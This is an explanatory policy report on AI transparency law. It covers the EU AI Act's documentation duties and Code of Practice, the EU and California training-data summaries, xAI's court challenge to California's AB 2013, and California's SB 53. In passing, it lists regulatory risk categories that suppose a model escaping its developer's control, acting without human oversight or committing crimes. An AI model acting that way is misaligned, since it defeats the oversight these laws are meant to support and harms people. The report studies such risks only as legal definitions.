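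Many more companies adapt models than build them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines' rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes.

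These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 56 required the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that would help providers meet their duties, "taking into account international approaches". The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, contains the full text. Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2024 comparison of six policies, was also a vice-chair and helped run the group on transparency.

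The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the much longer Safety and Security Chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and a board of member states endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025.

Signing is voluntary, and commentators disagree about how much protection it gives. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published, but the Code's own objectives say that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it uses that term for the Code.

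The first list of signatories, published on the day of the endorsement, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. It must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the burden of proof is on the company. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. The firm expects the AI Office, for practical reasons, to look for comparable standards from companies that did not sign, but argues that holding them to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

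### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories commit to documenting all the information in the *Model Documentation Form* by the time they place a model on the market. They do not have to use the form itself, so a company can reuse a document written for another government if it contains the same facts. The form has eight blocks, with tick boxes beside each item for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers.

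| Block | Given to downstream providers | Available to authorities on request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | The same, plus proof of authenticity, such as a secure hash |
| Model properties | Architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, number of parameters as a range | Architecture, types of inputs and outputs, number of parameters |
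| Distribution and licences | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence | Distribution channels in the EU, level of access through each, link to the licence |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of product, required hardware and software | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of product |
| Training process | Nothing | Main stages and techniques, reasons for key design choices |
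| Data | Type, broad category of source, methods of cleaning and processing | The same, plus how the provider obtained the data, its quantity and scope, and any checks for illegal content and bias |
| Compute | Nothing | Training time, total operations |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training, compute used for a sample task after training |

The AI Office can get some facts in more detail than other recipients. It can ask for the number of parameters to two significant figures, but everyone else gets one of eight ranges, such as 100 to 500 billion. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" among the things a downstream provider should receive, so by giving these providers only a range, the drafters put trade secrets ahead of disclosure. Similarly, the AI Office can learn that training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude.

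In the training and data sections of the form, the provider gives explanations as well as figures. It describes each stage of training and its purpose, with a recommended length of up to 400 words, and has another 200 words to explain its main choices. An example supplied with the form describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains on human preferences to make its answers more useful. For data, the provider ticks categories of source, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, which all readers of the form can see. Only authorities see its explanation of how it obtained and selected the material and, where the public summary does not already cover this, how it acquired the rights to data from third parties. The recommended lengths across the form add up to about 3,000 words.

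The form has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53 includes them in the technical documentation and downstream providers are supposed to gain a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A company choosing a model for a medical product would learn the licence and the maximum input size from the form, but not how often the model makes mistakes. The smile detector's 2018 model card was more useful in this respect. A downstream provider has to ask for evaluation results separately or rely on what the developer has published.

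The numbers may also be hard to compare. The Act allows the Commission to set official methods for measuring compute and energy, and where it has not, each provider describes its own. For compute after training, the provider also chooses the task to measure, such as generating 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for equally efficient models.

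The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, gives the deadlines. The provider must have the documentation ready when the model reaches the EU market, update it when relevant facts change, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. It should give downstream providers their part of the form without being asked. If they need more information to understand the model or meet their own legal duties, the provider must answer their request within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

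Authorities receive their part of the documentation only on request, and all requests go through the AI Office. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items that are strictly necessary for the task. Officials must keep the answers confidential. The form has the fixed contents that Bommasani and his colleagues wanted, but no item on it is public by default. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation.

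### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of some open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or the information for downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Qualifying providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative in Europe, as other non-EU providers must. All qualifying providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content.

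The Commission interprets these conditions strictly in its guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask for separate permission. A provider that charges for the model cannot use the exemption either.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however open its licence is. Llama 3.1-405B is well over the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, so the Act presumes that a model of that size needs full documentation. The Commission could also designate a smaller open model as having systemic risk.

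The exemption makes more sense for downstream providers than for authorities. A provider that can download a model can test it thoroughly and often needs less help from the developer. But an authority cannot learn from the weights how much energy the training used or why the developer made particular design choices, so it could have a fuller record of a closed model than of an open one with the same abilities.

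### Safety frameworks under the Code

Signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks, but could write them however they liked. The Safety and Security Chapter specifies what these frameworks must contain. It also lists four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Companies must then look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and public health.

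For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company then describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, and gives its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

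The framework must also cover:

- the points in development at which the company will run quicker, lighter tests;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over decisions to release a model;
- how the company will revise the framework.

Under Zacherl's text of the Code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. This commitment is stronger than those in most of the 2023 texts, but the company still sets its own criteria. It can express a risk estimate as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, or just as "moderate". Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models while both following the Code.

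The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

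In the Safety and Security Model Report, the company applies its framework to a particular model. It submits the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report has five main parts.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of the model | Training, capabilities, versions and expected uses; the principles it is meant to follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) |
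| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would change that conclusion, and how the company made the decision |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | Risk estimates, test results and methods, safety and security measures with their limits, and development plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using any |
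| Wider changes | Developments that could affect risk management, such as new training techniques or model reasoning that humans find harder to read |

The core of the report is the company's reasons for proceeding. The company must explain how its test results and safeguards together make the risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because it cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If users later found that additional software let the model carry one out without that help, the argument would fail and the company would have to update the report.

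The rules on evidence are stricter than those on risk estimates. The company must provide all test results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how it scored the tests and what it did to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation to help officials interpret the scores. The AI Office can ask for many more. A company would therefore have to disclose differences in prompting like those behind the published Gemini and GPT-4 scores, though only to the AI Office.

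The company must update the report whenever it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. If the cause is a change the company is making to the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model will replace the current one within a month, or the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe.

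A company that cannot finish on time may send the first report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding, so the AI Office should always have the company's main safety argument around the time of release.

### Outside evaluators and public summaries

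Developers usually test their own models and have an interest in the result, so the Code also requires independent evaluators to test for systemic risks. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or managerially. They also need expertise in the particular risk, adequate information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The developer must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

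One of the two exceptions applies if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find one. It can still release the model, but it must treat the lack of outside testing as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different dangers from it. The reference can be a model that has been through the full process under the Code, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The older model qualifies even if no independent evaluator tested it, provided there is no reason to think its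 risks are unacceptable. The exception saves a company from repeating expensive tests on a smaller version of an existing model, but it also allows some models to be judged safe by comparison with a model that never met the new standard.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model versions. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings. Normally, it cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluations may become the public's best source of information, because evaluators can publish their conclusions even when the developer's report stays confidential.

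The Code places only a weak duty on companies to publish their own documents. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish summaries for models that count as similarly safe or safer. The Code does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the initial decision. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to tell the public more about their frameworks than the Code requires.

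### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused to sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Other companies had raised similar objections during the drafting. One industry submission argued that the proposed access for external evaluators went well beyond existing practice, in which developers gave selected assessors limited access under strict conditions. It called for the Code to accept alternatives such as outside research and bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

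The objection has some merit on outside evaluators. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not require the evaluators to be independent. Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", which implies that internal testing could be enough. The Code made external evaluation the default and allowed internal evaluation alone only as an exception. The Code's measures on company management are also hard to find in the Act. They include guidance on which executives should oversee risk and examples of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous staff surveys.

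Defenders of the Code can point to Article 56, under which codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, and a code that only repeated Article 55 would have added nothing. The Act also requires evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art, a standard that can become more demanding without a change in the law. If the state of the art includes independent testing, a company that relies only on its own tests may fall short of the Act as well as the Code.

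Evidence also suggests that many of the measures were already familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the claim that the Code was impractical, although a passage in a policy does not prove that the company follows it. The comparison does not settle whether the Code exceeded the Act, because companies may volunteer to do things that no law requires.

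The Code seems to go beyond the plain wording of Article 55 in places, especially on outside evaluators, while staying largely within the task that Article 56 set. No company has to sign it. If the Commission insists that companies that refuse use close equivalents of the Code's methods, Meta's objection becomes much stronger. If it accepts well-argued alternatives, the extra detail binds only the signatories.

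Latham & Watkins warned that the Code involves significant administrative work and may conflict with companies' existing procedures. But it noted that the final copyright chapter had dropped a reference to a contested recital that says providers should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train their models. The firm suggested that a company could therefore sign that chapter without changing its current practices very much.

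The Safety and Security Chapter's lead drafters said in a statement in Zacherl's edition that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. They feared that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it, add other criteria or create a quick way for providers to contest their classification. They also wanted a review of the chapter about every two years and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. The threshold was still 10^25 in the amended Act of July 2026.

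### What the AI Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify the rules. Its most prominent change was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models or add to their documentation duties.

The Omnibus did not change the four basic duties, the open-source exemption or the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and it marks nothing in Article 53. The wording of Article 55 is also unchanged in Osborne Clarke's copy. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists the eight most important changes, and none of them is a new duty for general-purpose models.

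The Omnibus made the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. A developer that offers both a model and a chatbot built on it will therefore deal with the same regulator for both. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office clearer powers to inspect companies, remotely or on site.

Another amendment changes who judges whether a code of practice covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office and the board of member states used to decide this together. The Commission now decides after taking "utmost account" of the board's opinion. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the main effect is that the board now advises instead of sharing the decision.

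The delay for high-risk systems may still reduce requests for the Model Documentation Form, because national authorities would mainly need it to check high-risk products that one company has built on another company's model. Many of those products were due to come under the Act's requirements in August 2026. Orrick gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Providers of general-purpose models must keep the documentation ready in the meantime.

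## Training-data disclosure in Europe and California, 2024 to 2026

Like the EU, California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, under a law, AB 2013, that took effect in January 2026. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to name individual works, but xAI still considers the California law too intrusive and is asking a court to block it.

### Why training data is hard to document

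Training data is hard to document largely because there is so much of it. The EU's top size band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 57,000 years to read that much text. Developers have to rely on automated counts and on the documentation that came with the data, which is often sparse. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an analysis by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face, of which only 3.47% described their source data.

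Listing sources can also invite expensive copyright suits. Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Developers must also find any personal information in their data before they can describe it. They also treat their choice of data as a trade secret. xAI said in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

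### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) officially explains the template. The Commission published it on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to use the template began. The template covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

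In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any earlier model it built on, and describes the data as a whole, including the languages, the kinds of content and the date of the most recent material. The provider indicates the size of the data by ticking one of three bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The bands are so wide that one model in the middle band for text could have 10,000 times as much data as another. The provider does not have to reveal the mix, so a reader cannot tell whether computer code made up 5% of the data or 50%.

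The second part lists the sources, with a different level of detail for each category.

- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links to each large dataset that anyone can download for free. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, used for the model. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed datasets.** The provider discloses only whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which types of data. The Commission's reasoning is that those rights holders already know, because they are parties to the contracts.
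- **Other private datasets.** The provider names the main ones if they are publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Scraped data.** The provider names its crawlers (programs that collect web pages) and explains their purpose and whether they respected paywalls and opt-out signals. It also gives the collection period, the kinds of website and a list of domains.
- **User data.** The provider discloses whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
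- **Synthetic data.** If the provider trained on the output of another AI model, it names that model if it is on the market. It describes any other model it used, including its own unreleased ones.
- **Other sources.** This covers material such as digitised books and data that the provider paid people to label.

The most revealing item a provider must disclose is a list of the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 3 million domains would list 300,000, while a small firm that scraped the same sites would list 1,000.

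Even the longer list gives only domain names, such as "example.com", so a writer whose blog is on a large shared platform would see the platform's name but not whether the model trained on her posts. A provider that uses a ready-made web archive, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains inside it. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a site missing from the list, but providers can refuse.

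The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law lets companies mine online works unless the owner has opted out, so the provider explains how it respected those opt-outs. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

### The twelve items in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* on 28 September 2024. The law applies to any generative AI system or service released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, whether or not they pay for it. It covers companies, individuals and public agencies that build such a system for the public or substantially modify one. It has no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users. It exempts only systems that serve solely to protect security and integrity or to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

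The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, covering at least:

1. their sources or owners;
2. how they further the purpose of the system;
3. the number of data points, which can be a range, or an estimate if a dataset keeps changing;
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels used or, for data without labels, its general characteristics;
5. whether they include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
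6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, with the option of explaining why.

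Several items need only a yes or no, and the answers are often predictable because any model trained on a broad sample of the web has almost certainly used copyrighted material and personal information. Other items are more informative, but the law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and it is unclear whether a developer must answer for each dataset or can describe them all together. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup argues that a single collective summary would contradict the law's purpose and text.

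| | EU training-content summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | General-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Generative systems and services available to Californians |
| Level of detail | Official template with size bands, names of large public datasets and a list of domains | Summary in the developer's own words on at least twelve subjects |
| Small firms | Shorter list of domains | No special rule |
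| Synthetic data | Whether used, and which models produced it | Whether used |
| User data | Separate questions about conversations and other products | No separate item, but relevant to sources and personal information |
| Place of publication | Provider's website and everywhere it publicly distributes the model | Developer's website |
| Updating | Every six months if further training changes the content of the summary, or sooner if the change is significant | Before any new version or update that materially changes functions or performance |
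| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty in the law itself |

A California legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to punish developers, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosures (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). In the EU, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works.

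### One model under both laws

Suppose a large company trains a model on 12 trillion tokens of text. The company's crawler collected most of the text from 3 million domains, and the rest comes from one newspaper's licensed archive and users' chats with an earlier model.

In the EU summary, the company would tick the largest size band for text, describe its crawler and attach a list of 300,000 domains. For the newspaper licence, it would tick "yes" to having a licence and "text" as the data type, without naming the paper. It would also tick "yes" for training on users' chats.

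On a page for California, the company would report that the data included copyrighted material and personal information, that it had licensed some of the data, and when it had collected and first used the data. It could leave out a list of domains but would have to give a rough number of data points, perhaps counting each web page or chat as one. Under "sources or owners", it might name the newspaper or write only "licensed news content", depending on how strictly it read the law.

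The owner of a popular recipe site would probably find its domain in the EU list but not in the Californian summary. The owner of a small blog would probably learn nothing definite from either. A newspaper that wanted to know which rival had sold its archive might find the answer only in the Californian summary.

The company could still meet both laws with one document. The template has optional comment boxes that could hold the extra items California requires, such as the date of first use. Combining the disclosures would take some work, but neither law forbids anything the other requires.

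### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. It also considers the law too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

The result of the free-speech claim may depend on which test the courts apply. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. For commercial speech, the more lenient *Central Hudson* test requires the state to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which applies to some purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, is even easier for the state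 to meet.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from the decision. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, before relying on a model, a consumer might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for the state to meet than the *Zauderer* test, and still decided that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, since further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

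The judge was less sympathetic to xAI's argument that the law was vague. He reasoned that the list of twelve items clarified the term "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

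xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that California had asserted only an interest in satisfying "consumer curiosity", which the judge had acknowledged was not enough, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. It added in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replied that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, which help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. It also pointed out that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

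Several outside groups supported the state. The Knight Institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). A group of AI researchers and non-profits argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They thought secrecy could hide problems such as benchmark contamination, in which the training data includes the questions used to test the model.

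California's point about trade secrets is strong because a company can describe its sources broadly and still cover all twelve items. xAI's best answer is that the list is open-ended, so the state could later demand more. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force. The court is considering only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues.

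Legal experts worry that a broad ruling could nullify transparency laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The court could also take a narrower approach, as it did with California's climate disclosure rules in November. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations but paused the rules on indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

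### The first published summaries

In January 2026, almost seven months before the Commission could fine anyone, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the public training-data summaries that the EU requires (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had published a "data summary" for Phi-4 that closely resembled the EU template but didn't mention the legal duty.

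They scored these five documents on up to 242 points each, giving more weight to important facts such as the names of data sources. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measured whether readers could find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
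| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Most problems with the first four were easy to fix. SpeakLeash, for instance, had referred readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets in the summary. Microsoft's document had more serious faults. Microsoft left out the section on user data, and when asked whether it had used public data, it answered that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

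The high scores show that a small team can complete the template properly, but not that the summaries are true, because the evaluators worked from the documents, not the training data. A developer can also score high because it has little to disclose. Bria AI reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little. Five documents, mostly from developers with open models, also reveal little about how a large company with a closed model would complete the template.

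Larger companies have published summaries of their training data under California's law, but the summaries are broad. OpenAI describes the data for all its systems together, in categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says its data collection began around 2018. xAI has posted a summary with similarly broad categories while challenging the law in court.

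### Too vague or too revealing

A rights holder who wants to sue or negotiate a licence needs to know whether a developer used a particular work. An illustrator reading a California summary may learn of a dataset to investigate and the years it was collected, but not whether it contains her drawings. If the developer bought its data through a broker, the summary may name only the broker. The Commission believed it had no power to require a list of works, because the AI Act calls only for a "summary".

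Rights holders may struggle to get a full account of a developer's training data even in court. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Developers reply that good data is expensive to find and that a competitor could copy their choices from a published list. This objection applies more to the EU's list of domains than to California's summary, which can be as general as the ones OpenAI and xAI have posted. But even the EU list leaves out much of what a competitor would want to know, including how the developer filtered the pages and how much of each source it used.

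Answering individual requests would suit developers and website owners better than publishing a longer list. The owner of a small website could find out whether a developer had scraped it, and the developer's competitors would not see the answer. The Commission already recommends such a system, but developers have little reason to take part while it remains voluntary.

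## California, New York and Illinois write frontier-model laws, 2025 to 2026

AB 2013 covers training data but does not require developers to disclose how they test a model for danger. California dealt with severe risks in a separate law, SB 53, which took effect on the same day, 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois then adopted most of SB 53's wording, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 and these two laws apply to frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

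### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have controlled what developers did as well as what they published. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Cloud companies would have had to check whether their customers planned to train a covered model.

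Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what the models could do.

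He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 it published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues. The report bases its case for transparency on the fact that developers know more than anyone else about their models' risks. It draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid their research. If AI developers have to disclose the risks they find, their safeguards and why they think those safeguards are adequate, policymakers get the evidence they need to decide whether stricter rules are justified, and companies that build on the models can adjust their own precautions.

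This was a good answer to the veto, since disclosure would supply the evidence that Newsom had found missing. It supports starting with transparency but leaves open whether transparency is enough. The legislature seems to have recognized this, since it warned in SB 53's findings that safety will also depend on developers taking due care, and that smaller models may need further legislation.

Wiener's second bill followed the report's approach, and amendments then narrowed it considerably. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed in July 2025 still required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Amendments had removed the audit requirement by September.

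| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | $100 million in annual revenue | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Power to change the definitions | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
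| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, or 30% for a repeat offence | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Not a separate item | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

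### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory qualifies if its parent company's revenue is above that amount.

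The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the law probably doesn't cover a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, although the wording is not entirely clear.

Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

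- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes bias and any harm that builds up slowly over thousands of small incidents. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader.

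Newsom's objection to SB 1047 could also be made against SB 53, which still uses size to identify dangerous models. As a partial remedy, the legislature required the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, though the department cannot change them itself. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere, whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

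### Duties in the two tiers

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one and comply with it |
| Transparency report at release | Seven basic facts | Four summaries about catastrophic risk |
| Internal use of models | None | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | None |
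| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
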